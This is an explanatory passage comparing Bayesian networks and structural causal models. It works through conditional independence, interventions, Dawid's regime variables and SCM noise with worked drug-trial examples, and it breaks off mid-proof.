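# Structural causal models and Bayesian networks: exogenous noise, structural functions and what counts as a parent

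## Background: graphs, probabilities and three kinds of causal question

Bayesian networks and structural causal models are mathematical descriptions of how a set of quantities depend on one another. Both use a graph, a diagram with one point for each quantity and arrows between the points. In a Bayesian network, each quantity also has a table of probabilities, which lists how likely its values are for every combination of values of the quantities with arrows pointing to it. In a structural causal model, each quantity instead has a function that computes it exactly from those same values and one further input, usually unobserved, called noise. All the randomness in the model comes from the noise.

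The functional style is the older of the two. The American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright was drawing path diagrams in 1921, and econometricians were writing causal equations with error terms by the 1940s. The computer scientist Judea Pearl coined the term "Bayesian network" in 1985 and went on to work with both styles. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, the opening chapter of his book *Causality*, Pearl (2009) compared the two and stated a preference for functions, partly because he held that some causal ideas make sense only with them. Explaining which ideas these are, and why others disagree, requires a little probability and some vocabulary for graphs.

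### Variables and probabilities

A variable is any feature of a case that can take more than one value, such as the colour of someone's shoes, a blood pressure reading, or whether a patient lives. It is a random variable if each of its possible values has a probability. By convention, a capital letter such as X names the variable and a lower-case x stands for one of its values.

One example will do for most purposes. Some patients have a disease from which people sometimes recover unaided, and there is a drug for it. Let X = 1 if a patient takes the drug and X = 0 if not; let Y = 1 if the patient recovers and Y = 0 if not. Researchers run a randomised trial, in which a coin flip decides who gets the drug. Of the treated patients 70% recover, and of the untreated 40%. With a thousand patients and a fair coin, the results come out like this:

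| | Recovered (Y = 1) | Did not recover (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug (X = 1) | 350 | 150 | 500 |
| Did not take it (X = 0) | 200 | 300 | 500 |

The conditional probability of recovery given the drug, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), is the proportion of recoveries among those who took it. In general P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) is above zero. Here that is 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7, and the same sum for the untreated gives 0.2 / 0.5 = 0.4. (Pearl reads probabilities as degrees of belief. Hernán and Robins (2024), in *Causal Inference*, a textbook for epidemiologists, treat them as proportions in a population so large that luck no longer matters. The second reading is easier to picture, and the arithmetic is the same.)

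We can also condition the other way round. Of the 550 patients who recovered, 350 had taken the drug, so P(X = 1 | Y = 1) is about 0.64. Recovery is evidence of having taken the drug, although it did not cause anyone to take it. A conditional probability does not show which variable, if either, causes the other.

Two variables are independent when learning the value of one does not change the probabilities of the other. In the trial, X and Y are dependent because the recovery rate is 0.55 across all thousand patients but 0.7 among those who took the drug. They would be independent if both rows of the table showed the same rate.

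X and Y are conditionally independent given Z if, once Z is known, learning Y gives no further information about X. In symbols, P(x | y, z) = P(x | z) for all values with P(y, z) > 0. Statisticians write this as X ⊥⊥ Y | Z and sometimes say that Z "screens off" X from Y.

Pearl's standard example has five variables: the season, whether it rains, whether a garden sprinkler is on, whether the pavement is wet, and whether it is slippery. The owner sets the sprinkler in advance according to the season, so it runs mostly in the dry months. Rain and sprinkler are then dependent, because a running sprinkler suggests a dry season, which makes rain less likely. For someone who already knows the season, the sprinkler gives no further evidence about rain, so the two are conditionally independent given the season. If this person also finds the pavement wet, rain and sprinkler become dependent again,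 because learning that the sprinkler was off makes rain a more likely explanation. Extra information can therefore create a dependence as well as remove one.

### Graphs

A graph has nodes, one for each variable, and arrows between some of them. A directed path is a route along the arrows that always runs from tail to head. If no directed path leads from any node back to itself, the graph is a directed acyclic graph, or DAG. The sprinkler story has an obvious one:

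- season → rain
- season → sprinkler
- rain → wet pavement
- sprinkler → wet pavement
- wet pavement → slippery pavement

If an arrow points from one variable to another, the first is a parent of the second, and the second is a child of the first. The wet pavement has two parents, rain and sprinkler. If a directed path leads from one variable to another, the first is an ancestor of the second, and the second is a descendant of the first. Season is an ancestor of every other variable here. The sprinkler's descendants are the wet pavement and the slippery pavement, and its non-descendants include rain and season. Many texts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), also count every variable as its own descendant. This convention is useful because it keeps a variable off the list of its own non-descendants.

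Whether one variable is a parent of another depends on which variables the modeller includes. If the modeller leaves the wet pavement out of the sprinkler graph, rain and the sprinkler become parents of the slippery pavement.

*Causal Inference* (Wang, Richardson and Robins, 2025), a review that compares the main formal approaches to causation, introduces DAGs separately as bare diagrams, as summaries of which variables are conditionally independent of which, and as claims about causes. The second and third readings differ even with two variables. The graph X → Y fits the drug trial because the whole table can be computed from P(X) and P(Y | X). But the table can also be computed from P(Y) and P(X | Y), so the graph Y → X, in which recovery is the parent and the drug the child, fits equally well. We cannot choose between the graphs from the counts alone. We can rule out Y → X as a causal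 graph because a coin determined who took the drug.

### Three questions about one drug

"How well does the drug work?" can mean at least three things, and the comparison between the two kinds of model depends on distinguishing them. Pearl arranges them as a ladder, from seeing to doing to imagining. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) named the ladder the Pearl Causal Hierarchy in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*.

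We can answer questions about **seeing** by observation alone. For example, we can estimate how often people who take the drug recover, P(Y = 1 | X = 1), by counting recoveries among them. In the trial this probability is 0.7. In ordinary life, where patients and doctors choose whether to use the drug, it could take almost any value, because people who take the drug may differ from those who don't.

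Hernán and Robins show how far this can mislead with an invented population, the twenty members of Zeus's extended family, some of whom receive heart transplants. Seven of the thirteen with transplants die (54%), as do three of the seven without (43%), so the operation looks harmful. But because the family is fictional, Hernán and Robins can also stipulate what would have happened to each member either way. Ten of the twenty would die if all had transplants, and ten would die if none did. We would expect the two comparisons to differ like this if the sicker relatives were the ones who got transplants.

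**Doing.** How many would recover if everyone took the drug? This question is about an intervention, which sets X to 1 from outside and leaves every other mechanism unchanged. Pearl writes P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) to distinguish intervening from observing that X is 1. For example, finding the sprinkler off is a clue about the season, but turning it off yourself is not.

In a randomised trial, seeing and doing give the same probabilities because a coin flip decides who is treated. Education or health insurance may influence who takes a drug outside a trial, but they don't affect X within one. Hernán and Robins imagine that the research assistants misunderstood their instructions and treated the wrong group. The conclusions would not change, because chance alone made the groups and either could stand in for the other. In their idealised trial, the risk of death is 0.3 among the treated and 0.6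 among the untreated, which are the drug example's figures expressed as deaths. By "ideal" they mean that everybody sticks to the assigned treatment, nobody drops out, the treatment comes in a single version, and the assignment is double-blind. Under these conditions, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.7 and P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.4, so giving the drug to everyone instead of no one would add 30 recoveries per 100 patients.

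**Imagining.** A counterfactual question is about what would have happened in a particular case if one thing had been different, given what did happen. For example, would a patient who took the drug and recovered have recovered without it? If Y₀ is the outcome a patient would have without the drug, the probability that a patient like her would have recovered without it is P(Y₀ = 1 | X = 1, Y = 1).

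Wang and colleagues borrow an example from a textbook by Peters and co-authors which shows that the third question is more than the second put in the past tense. Someone offers a player $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly. The player says heads and loses. As a policy, saying heads rather than tails has zero effect, since each wins half the time. But given that the player said heads and lost, the coin must have landed tails, so saying tails on that flip would have made a difference of $10,000. Knowing the outcome changes the answer only because the question is about this particular flip. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) draws the same contrast in terms of time, with interventional questions typically prospective and counterfactual ones retrospective.

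The trial does not settle the question about the recovered patient. She is one of the 350 patients in the top left cell of the table, and nobody saw how any of them would have fared without the drug. More patients would not help because, as Pearl remarks in his note on the ladder, *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, researchers cannot rerun a trial on the same treated people to see what would have happened to them untreated. The family of Zeus shows how an average can hide individual effects. Ten of the twenty members die if everyone receives the transplant, and ten die if no one does. Yet, by stipulation, the transplant kills six who would have lived and saves six who would have died. In a real population, nobody knows which people belong to these two groups.

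According to Pearl, someone who can answer counterfactual questions, at the top of the ladder, can also answer the other two kinds. He argues that the reverse does not hold, because experiments alone do not reveal what would have happened to the participants if they had been treated differently, and observations alone do not reveal the effects of actions. For instance, a shop's past sales figures are a poor guide to what will happen if it doubles its prices, because customers will react to the change.

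Not everyone accepts that counterfactuals, the top rung, belong to science. The statistician Philip Dawid has argued since 2000 that causal inference can do without them, and that Pearl's treatment of them depends on metaphysical assumptions with no empirical justification. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, describes the dispute as newly revived after a long quiet spell. Pearl replies that scientific, legal and everyday language is full of counterfactuals. A civil court, for example, holds that a defendant caused an injury if, more likely than not, it would not have happened without the defendant's act. This is a good reason to want an answer to a counterfactual question, but a weaker reason to think that every such question has one. Hernán and Robins mostly assume that each person's outcome under each treatment is fixed in advance, but they also consider a patient,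 Zeus, who has a 90% chance of dying with a transplant and a 10% chance without it. In that case, there may be no fact about what would have happened to him under the other treatment.

### The drug's effect in each model

A causal Bayesian network is a Bayesian network that also gives correct answers about interventions. It represents the drug's effect as a table in which recovery has probability 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it. A structural causal model represents the effect as a fixed function, Y = f(X, U), where the noise U covers everything else that affects a patient's recovery. Two patients with the same X and the same U always have the same outcome, and 0.7 is the share of patients whose U leads to recovery when X = 1.

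Structural causal models and causal Bayesian networks are closely related. Galhotra and Halpern (2024), in *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, define both over the same kinds of variables and point out that a function is a special kind of probability table in which one outcome has probability 1 for each setting of the inputs. Conversely, Pearl cites a 1993 result by Druzdzel and Simon that for every Bayesian network there is a set of functions, with suitable noise, that generates the same probabilities. He adds that when the noise terms are independent of one another, functions can reproduce every result about interventions that a causal Bayesian network gives.

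The two models often agree on questions about seeing and doing, so a researcher who wants only the 0.7 and the 0.4 can use whichever is more convenient. The following sections cover how they differ on the patient who recovered, what counts as a parent, what it means for noise terms to be independent, and whether U has to represent anything in the world.

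## The distributional view: a graph and conditional probabilities

The probability tables in a Bayesian network are conditional distributions, one for each variable given its parents. Multiplying them together gives the joint distribution, which is the probability of every combination of values of all the variables at once:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | pa₁) × P(x₂ | pa₂) × … × P(xₙ | paₙ)

Here paᵢ stands for the values of the parents of Xᵢ, and a variable without parents contributes its plain probability. Statisticians call this product a factorisation. For the sprinkler graph it is:

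P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) × P(rain | season) × P(sprinkler | season) × P(wet | rain, sprinkler) × P(slippery | wet)

If each of the five variables has two values, there are 32 combinations, and specifying the joint distribution directly takes 31 numbers, since the probabilities add up to 1. The factors on the right take only 11 because some pairs of variables have no arrow between them. If every pair had one, the factors would also take 31.

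The factorisation follows from the chain rule of probability. For any ordering of the variables, the joint distribution is the product of each variable's distribution given all the earlier ones. Suppose we choose an order in which parents come before their children. Under the Markov condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so we can drop every earlier variable that is not a parent. In the sprinkler example, P(wet | season, rain, sprinkler) becomes P(wet | rain, sprinkler), because the season gives no further information about the pavement once we know about the rain and the sprinkler. (For a given order, Pearl defines a variable's Markovian parents as a minimal set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones.) The converse also holds, so a distribution has the factorisation exactly when it satisfies the Markov condition.

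Other independencies follow from the Markov condition, and we can find them mechanically by moralisation, which *What Is a Causal Graph?* (Dawid, 2024) sets out in three steps. Suppose we want to know whether rain and sprinkler are independent given the season. First, we keep only the nodes in the question and their ancestors, which removes the wet and slippery pavements. Next, we join any two nodes that share a child but have no arrow between them, and remove all the arrowheads. Finally, we check whether every remaining route from rain to sprinkler passes through the season. It does, so the two are independent given the season. If we also know that the pavement is wet, the wet pavement stays in the graph and its two parents, rain and sprinkler, are joined directly. The graph then no longer implies that they are independent, which fits the earlier observation that a wet pavement makes each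 of them evidence about the other.

### Arrows that can point either way

The graphs X → Y and Y → X fitted the drug trial equally well because neither implies any independence between the two variables. Statisticians call two graphs Markov equivalent when they imply the same conditional independencies. A simple test for this, proved around 1990, is whether the graphs have the same connections, ignoring direction, and the same "immoralities", which are places where two unconnected nodes point to a common child. In Dawid's three-variable example, the graphs A → B → C, A ← B ← C and A ← B → C all imply only that A and C are independent given B. The graph A → B ← C has the same connections but contains an immorality, and it implies instead that A and C are independent when we know nothing about B.

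Dawid concludes that an arrow in a Bayesian network has no meaning of its own. Independence is symmetric, so he finds it a little odd that arrows can represent it, and he compares them to the construction lines on an architect's plan, which help with the drawing but correspond to nothing in the house. He thinks much causal discovery research depends on forgetting this. Researchers look for conditional independencies in observational data, draw a graph that represents them, and then read its arrows as causes. They state assumptions that connect independence to causation, such as that a variable is independent of its non-effects given its direct causes. Dawid objects that "direct cause" then needs a definition that doesn't refer to the graph, and he knows of almost no work that offers one.

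### Severity, and deleting a factor

Outside a trial, people who are very ill may be keener to take a drug than people who are not. Let Z = 1 if a patient's illness is severe and Z = 0 if it is mild, and suppose that half of all patients are severe cases. Of the severe cases 80% take the drug, and of the mild cases 20%. Recovery depends on both severity and the drug, and a thousand patients come out like this:

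| | Took the drug | Recovered | Did not take it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe (Z = 1) | 400 | 200 (50%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Mild (Z = 0) | 100 | 90 (90%) | 400 | 240 (60%) |
| All patients | 500 | 290 (58%) | 500 | 260 (52%) |

Within each row the drug adds 30 percentage points to the recovery rate. In the bottom row it seems to add only 6 points, because most of the people who took it were severe cases to begin with.

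The natural graph has arrows from Z to X, from Z to Y and from X to Y, so the factorisation is P(z) × P(x | z) × P(y | x, z). To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we need a rule for turning this distribution into another one. The rule is to delete the factor of the variable that we set and leave the other factors alone:

P(z, y | do(X = x)) = P(z) × P(y | x, z)

This is the truncated factorisation. In the graph, it corresponds to removing the arrows that point into X. Deleting P(x | z) makes sense because severity no longer influences who takes the drug, and keeping the other factors makes sense if the intervention changes neither how ill people are nor how the drug acts on them. Adding up over the two values of Z gives

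P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.4

These are the figures from the randomised trial. The observed 0.58 weights the same two recovery rates by how common severe cases are among people who chose the drug, so it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9.

The rule gives "causal Bayesian network" an exact meaning. Pearl's definition in *Causality* starts with a family of distributions, one for each intervention and one for no intervention. A graph is causal relative to that family if the truncated factorisation reproduces every member. The definition therefore depends on how the system behaves under intervention, as well as on a graph and a table.

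The calculation also works more generally. Giudice, Kuipers and Moffa (2024) note in *Bayesian Causal Inference with Gaussian Process Networks* that averaging over the parents of X always gives the effect of setting X, although another set of variables may give a more precise estimate from limited data. If Y is a parent of X, setting X does not change the distribution of Y. They also note that the graph of a causal Bayesian network must include every common cause of any two of its variables. If an unrecorded factor had made patients more likely both to take the drug and to recover, 0.7 would be wrong.

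Markov equivalence matters a great deal here. With three variables and an arrow between each pair, there are six possible acyclic graphs, one for each order in which the arrows can run. None of them implies any independence, so all six fit the thousand patients perfectly. But the truncated factorisation gives different answers depending on which one we use:

| Order of the variables along the arrows | Recovery if everyone takes the drug | Recovery if no one does |
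|---|---|---|
| Z, X, Y | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| X, Z, Y or X, Y, Z | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Z, Y, X or Y, Z, X or Y, X, Z | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If X comes first, neither of the other variables influences who takes the drug, and setting X is the same as observing it. If Y comes before X, the drug cannot affect recovery, and everybody's chance of recovering stays at the overall rate of 0.55. All six graphs would fit the data equally well even with a million patients, so more data would not help us choose between the rows. We choose the top row because we know people were ill before they took the drug and recovered afterwards. If the clinic had recorded severity a week into treatment, the order X, Z, Y would also be plausible.

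### Dawid's regime variable

To use truncated factorisation, a reader must know that the graph is meant causally, which the drawing does not show. In *Beware of the DAG!*, Dawid (2010) argued that drawing causal conclusions from observed independencies needed much more explicit justification than it usually received, and that researchers should keep their formal causal language separate from their causal intuitions. His decision-theoretic approach puts the causal content into an additional variable.

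For the drug, this variable F has three states. If F = 1, we give the drug to every patient, and if F = 0, we withhold it from every patient. If F is "idle", patients and doctors decide for themselves. X records whether a patient took the drug, while F records how that came about. F is a setting rather than a random variable, because it makes no sense to ask how probable it is that we are running an experiment. Dawid defines a causal effect without arrows or counterfactuals. The drug has a causal effect on recovery if the distribution of Y under F = 1 differs from its distribution under F = 0.

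The data usually come from the idle regime, but the question is about another regime. Logic alone does not connect the two, so we have to assume a connection and defend it. The simplest assumption, written Y ⊥⊥ F | X, is that once we know whether a patient took the drug, also knowing the regime would not change our prediction of recovery. Dawid calls this ignorability and thinks it is very rarely justifiable. It holds in a good randomised trial but fails in the severity example, where the recovery rate among people who took the drug is 0.58 when they chose it and 0.7 when everyone gets it. In *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (2014), Dawid also describes the absence of confounding as a relation between regimes.

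Two weaker assumptions are enough for the severity example:

- Z ⊥⊥ F, meaning that the proportion of severe cases is the same in every regime.
- Y ⊥⊥ F | (X, Z), meaning that among patients with the same severity and the same treatment, the recovery rate is the same in every regime.

The first step below is ordinary probability, and the second uses the two assumptions to replace F = 1 with F = idle:

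P(Y = 1 | F = 1) = Σ P(z | F = 1) × P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z, F = 1)

= Σ P(z | F = idle) × P(Y = 1 | X = 1, z, F = idle) = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.7

The sums run over the two values of Z. Everything in the last line comes from the table of observed patients, and the answer matches the one from the truncated factorisation. In *Extended Conditional Independence and Applications in Causal Inference* (2015), Dawid and Panayiota Constantinou worked out when the rules of conditional independence can be applied to a variable that has no probabilities. Most of the familiar rules still hold, but symmetry needs care. It holds when all the regime variables are to the right of the conditioning bar.

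Dawid draws these assumptions as an augmented graph, an ordinary graph with F added. The two graphs that fitted the trial equally well now imply different independences. The graph F → X → Y implies Y ⊥⊥ F | X, so the observed recovery rates carry over to an intervention. The graph F → X ← Y contains an immorality at X and implies Y ⊥⊥ F, so the drug has no effect on recovery.

Even in an augmented graph, Dawid does not read every arrow as a cause. In the severity example, the arrow from Z to X may not mean that severity leads people to take the drug. Old age might make them both more ill and readier to accept treatment. If we replace the arrow with such a hidden common cause, both of the assumptions above still hold, and the answer is still 0.7. To give every arrow a causal meaning, we would have to attach a regime variable to every node, and the result would be equivalent to Pearl's causal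 Bayesian network. But we would then also be making claims about what happens when someone sets the severity of a patient's illness. Dawid sees the ability to leave out irrelevant or meaningless interventions as an advantage of his method.

### One distribution over two worlds

Another way to avoid special causal notation is to add variables for the world after the intervention to the same probability model. *Position: Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner, 2025) illustrates this with an invented population of people who take aspirin for headaches. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and their headaches last longer. In the simulated data, a higher dose therefore goes with a longer headache, even though aspirin shortens headaches at every level of severity. With the paper's parameters, people who take a 10% larger dose have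 headaches that last about 6% longer on average, whereas assigning everyone a 10% larger dose would shorten headaches by about 9%.

Applied to our drug, the method gives every variable a double. Z, X and Y describe the patients we observed, and Z\*, X\* and Y\* describe a patient in a world where we decide who takes the drug. Let θ stand for all the unknown rates, such as the proportion of severe cases and the four recovery rates. The joint distribution of everything is

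P(θ) × [the product, over the observed patients, of P(z | θ) P(x | z, θ) P(y | x, z, θ)] × P(z\* | θ) q(x\*) P(y\* | x\*, z\*, θ)

We choose the factor q(x\*), for instance by deciding to give everyone the drug. It replaces P(x | z, θ), so X\* no longer depends on severity. We can learn about the other world from the observed patients only because the two worlds share θ. With enough observed patients, θ becomes nearly certain, and the probability that Y\* = 1 comes out at 0.7. The whole calculation consists of writing down a joint distribution and conditioning on the data.

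The graph for this joint distribution is an ordinary Bayesian network with more nodes. Mlodozeniec and colleagues regard the do-operator as a convenient abbreviation for such a model, since it lets us draw only the observed world and derive the intervened one by a rule. On this view, the word "causal" adds no mathematics to "Bayesian network", and they approvingly quote the machine learning researcher Taco Cohen's definition of a causal Bayesian network as "a Bayesian Network with the word 'causal' prepended". We use the word to signal that we intend to apply the rule and expect the result to be correct.

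Writing out both worlds takes more work, but it handles cases that the standard rule for do(X = x) does not. Suppose a health department advises mild cases to take the drug, and uptake among them rises from 20% to 60%. Severity still influences who takes the drug, so we replace P(x | z) with a new table instead of a fixed value. Recovery across all patients would rise from 0.55 to 0.61. We can also easily combine trial data with observational data, because both inform the same θ. The method doesn't need a graph. Mlodozeniec and colleagues describe a casino game in which a player throws a die and draws that many cards. The number of variables depends on the throw, so the game is awkward to draw as a graph but easy to write as a probabilistic program.

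They also say that the two-world model makes Markov equivalence harmless. All equivalent graphs of the *joint* model do give the same answer, but someone still has to decide which factors the two worlds share, and it is easy to get this wrong. In the aspirin example, suppose Z also included the level of prostaglandin, a substance involved in pain, measured after the dose. Copying the recipe and making Z\* independent of the dose would then cut off the main route by which aspirin works. The choice among the six graphs has become a choice about which factors to share, and it still depends on knowledge about headaches.

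### The case for stopping here, and Pearl's objection

These models seem to offer everything needed to decide what to do. Dawid argues for going no further, because structural functions and noise would not change any answer about seeing or doing, and no observations of Z, X and Y, in any regime, could tell us which functions or noise distributions were right. The distributional model does not specify whether a particular severe patient's recovery was settled in advance. Half of such patients recover on the drug, which may be due to unrecorded differences between them or to chance.

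An experiment could contradict the claims that remain. If we gave the drug to a large random sample of severe cases and 70% recovered instead of 50%, we would know that Dawid's second assumption was false. Wang and colleagues similarly describe his approach as staying entirely within the observable world. This is an advantage, but people usually turn to observational data because they cannot run the trial, so nobody tests the assumption. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give the example of a fever that affects how much aspirin people take and also indicates what kind of headache they have. If the survey left out fever, nothing in its answers would show that the calculation was wrong.

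Pearl has said that nobody can answer causal questions "without snapping out of statistical vocabulary", and that we need to add a do-operator to the language. His reason, which the table of six graphs illustrates, is that a distribution of observed variables does not determine how it would change if somebody intervened, so causal conclusions need further assumptions.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept the reason but reject the slogan. They think the disagreement is mostly about the word "statistical". If it covers only the associations among observed variables, Pearl is right by definition. But statisticians have always made assumptions that their data could not establish, and many of them study what happens when a distribution shifts between settings. Andrew Gelman, one of Pearl's critics, accepts that data analysis alone cannot solve causal problems. Pearl later distinguished "associational"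 from "causal" concepts instead, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues find clearer, though they object that it labels a very broad class of ideas causal. They seem to be right that the disagreement is mostly about a word, since neither side thinks that data from the thousand patients alone could give us 0.7.

Pearl's exchange with Dawid concerns a more substantial question, which is where the extra assumptions come from. In *Causation and decision*, Pearl (2022) grants that a regime variable F can do everything the do-operator does for questions about interventions. He used one himself in the early 1990s, then dropped it as redundant. He argues that nobody can decide which independencies involving F are true without already having a causal picture, and that people hold this picture as arrows showing which variable "listens to" which. He reports that after 37 years of working with Dawid's notation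 he still cannot tell whether a symbol is missing from a list of four independence statements, but he never doubts whether a graph represents what he knows. This is one expert's introspection and may not hold for everyone, though many people who have tried to check such a list will sympathise.

Dawid (2022), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, replied that Pearl had misread him. He starts from a graph that already contains F, rather than adding F to an observational graph, so that the causal assumptions are visible. He thinks that he and Pearl essentially agree about what a model must contain, but they disagree about variables that nobody can manipulate. Pearl wants to say that the moon causes the tides without imagining an intervention on the moon. Dawid concedes that his definition is about what happens when an agent intervenes, but he suggests that it might extend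 to relationships that stay the same across other kinds of regime, such as different hospitals. An example would be a diagnostic test whose error rates are the same wherever doctors use it.

Dawid calls "listening" an obscure metaphor. Pearl had anticipated this objection and offered a more formal alternative. He suggested drawing an arrow from X to Y if describing how Y depends on X for some individual case u requires a function y = f(x, u) in which x makes a difference.

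## The functional view: fixed functions and exogenous noise

The function y = f(x, u) in Pearl's proposal is one line of a structural causal model, or SCM. The complete model has such a line for every variable that it explains. It consists of:

- endogenous variables, whose values the model explains, such as whether a patient takes the drug and whether she recovers
- exogenous variables, or noise, whose values the model takes as given
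- one structural function for each endogenous variable, which computes its value from its parents and its noise
- a probability distribution over the exogenous variables.

Once the noise has its values, the functions compute everything else.

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) uses a similar definition but also requires the exogenous variables to be independent of one another. A modeller who thinks that two noise terms are related can meet this requirement by merging them into one exogenous variable that enters both functions. The simplest SCMs, which Pearl calls Markovian, have acyclic graphs and give each endogenous variable its own independent noise. According to *Structural causal models*, a chapter of University of Oxford course notes, some authors prefer the name "nonparametric structural equation models"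 because the definition does not require the functions to have any particular form.

The functions need not involve arithmetic. In *Introduction to Probabilities, Graphs, and Causal Models*, Pearl writes one for the wet pavement in his sprinkler example:

wet = (rain or sprinkler or trigger) and not inhibitor

The trigger and the inhibitor are both noise. The trigger stands for anything unlisted that could wet the pavement, such as a burst pipe, and the inhibitor stands for anything unlisted that could keep it dry, such as a plastic sheet. A probability table for the wet pavement needs four numbers, one for each combination of rain and sprinkler, but this function needs only the probabilities of a trigger and an inhibitor. It needs fewer numbers because we assume that the plastic sheet works as well against the sprinkler as against the rain.

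### Running a model by hand

We can write the drug trial as an SCM with two endogenous variables. X is a fair coin flip, so its function just copies its noise. Y has a noise term U, which is a random number between 0 and 1 with every value equally likely, and which is independent of the coin. The function for Y is:

Y = 1 exactly when U ≤ 0.4 + 0.3X

A patient recovers if her U is no higher than a threshold, which is 0.7 with the drug and 0.4 without it. Here are five patients:

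| Patient | Took the drug (X) | U | Threshold | Recovered (Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 0.62 | 0.7 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1 |
| E | 0 | 0.62 | 0.4 | 0 |

To find the recovery rate among people who took the drug, we put X = 1 into the function:

P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = P(U ≤ 0.7 | X = 1) = P(U ≤ 0.7) = 0.7

The second step holds because the coin gives no information about U. The last step holds because a random number between 0 and 1 has a 70% chance of being at most 0.7. The same calculation with X = 0 gives 0.4, so the SCM reproduces the results of the trial.

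The SCM also divides the patients into three groups that the trial does not show. Patients with U up to 0.4 recover with or without the drug, those with U between 0.4 and 0.7 recover only if they take it, and those with U above 0.7 do not recover either way. Patients B and E have the same U, so their outcomes differ only because of the coin. If we knew a patient's U, we could say for certain whether she would recover with the drug and whether she would recover without it.

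U is a single number, but it represents everything else that affects recovery, such as age, genes and how well the patient absorbs the drug. In *The Foundations of Causal Inference*, Pearl (2010) describes such background factors as part of physical reality, although others doubt that noise must always represent something real.

The severity example needs three functions, each with its own independent noise between 0 and 1:

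Z = 1 exactly when U_Z ≤ 0.5

X = 1 exactly when U_X ≤ 0.2 + 0.6Z

Y = 1 exactly when U_Y ≤ 0.6 + 0.3X − 0.4Z

These thresholds match the earlier table of a thousand patients. For instance, 80% of severe cases take the drug, and half of the severe cases who take it recover. To run the model for one patient, we draw three random numbers, say U_Z = 0.3, U_X = 0.9 and U_Y = 0.45, and work down the list. The patient is a severe case because 0.3 is below 0.5. She does not take the drug because 0.9 is above the threshold of 0.8 for severe cases. She does not recover because 0.45 is above her recovery threshold of 0.2.

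If the graph has no cycles, working down the list always gives exactly one solution, because every function's inputs are known by the time we reach it. Cycles can prevent this. Bongers and colleagues give the example of two variables that each copy the other, where any value solves the equations as long as both variables share it. If one of them instead equals the other plus 1, there is no solution.

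### What the equals sign means

A structural equation is an instruction for computing the variable on the left from the variables on the right, so rearranging it changes its meaning, unlike rearranging an equation in ordinary algebra. Pearl compares its equals sign to the assignment operator in programming, which many languages write as ":=".

Pearl illustrates the difference with an equation of the kind that Sewall Wright used. Let x be the severity of a disease, y the severity of a symptom, and u everything else that affects the symptom:

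y = βx + u

In the equation y = βx + u, β is the increase in the symptom y for each extra unit of disease x. We can rearrange the equation as x = (y − u) / β, and both versions hold for every patient. But suppose a doctor gives a painkiller that sets the symptom to zero. If y = βx + u is the structural equation, the painkiller replaces it with y = 0 and the disease doesn't change. If the rearranged version were structural, the painkiller would change the disease.

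If Z does not appear in the function for Y, then changing Z while holding Y's parents and noise constant leaves Y unchanged. A missing arrow therefore rules out a direct effect, whereas an arrow from X to Y only allows for one, and the data may show that it is small. This is why Pearl locates the causal assumptions of a diagram in its missing arrows.

### Intervention as replacing a function

To represent do(X = 1), we delete the function for X and write X = 1 in its place. The other functions and the distribution of the noise stay as they were. In the severity model this gives:

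Z = 1 exactly when U_Z ≤ 0.5

X = 1

Y = 1 exactly when U_Y ≤ 0.6 + 0.3X − 0.4Z

The patient with U_Z = 0.3 and U_Y = 0.45 is still a severe case, but now she takes the drug. Her threshold for recovery rises from 0.2 to 0.5, which is above her U_Y, so she recovers. Across all patients, P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) is 0.7, the same value we got by deleting a factor from the Bayesian network.

We can also replace a function with another function instead of a constant. For example, to represent the health department's advice to mild cases, we change the second line to "X = 1 exactly when U_X ≤ 0.6 + 0.2Z", and recovery across all patients is 0.61, as before. Three structural equations therefore describe many systems, since we can intervene on any of eight combinations of the variables, including none of them, and then choose the values.

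All of this depends on what Pearl calls autonomy, the assumption that changing one function does not change the others. This assumption can easily fail. If a government fixes the price of a product, shoppers may expect shortages and start hoarding, which changes the function that describes their buying. Pearl accepts this and says the modeller should then include the shoppers' expectations in the equations. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus* (2014), he goes further and puts the responsibility on the person asking the question. Someone who asks about do(price = 10) when the real policy also causes a panic has asked about the wrong intervention. This is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it gives little help to an official who does not know a policy's side effects in advance.

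### Why independent noise gives a Bayesian network

The severity SCM and the severity Bayesian network have the same observational and interventional distributions. Every acyclic SCM with independent noise terms matches its Bayesian network in this way, and the proof is short.

Because the graph has no cycles, we can number the endogenous variables V₁, …, Vₙ so that parents always come before their children. V₁ has no parents, so it is a function of its own noise U₁. V₂ can depend only on V₁ and U₂, so substituting the function for V₁ makes V₂ a function of U₁ and U₂. Continuing this substitution down the list shows that all the variables before Vᵢ are functions of U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁ alone.

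The noise term Uᵢ is independent of U₁, …, Uᵢ₋₁ taken together, so it is independent of anything we can compute from them, including all the earlier variables.

Now suppose we know the values of all the earlier variables and want the probability that Vᵢ takes the value vᵢ. The parents of Vᵢ are among the earlier variables, so we know their values paᵢ and can put them into the function:

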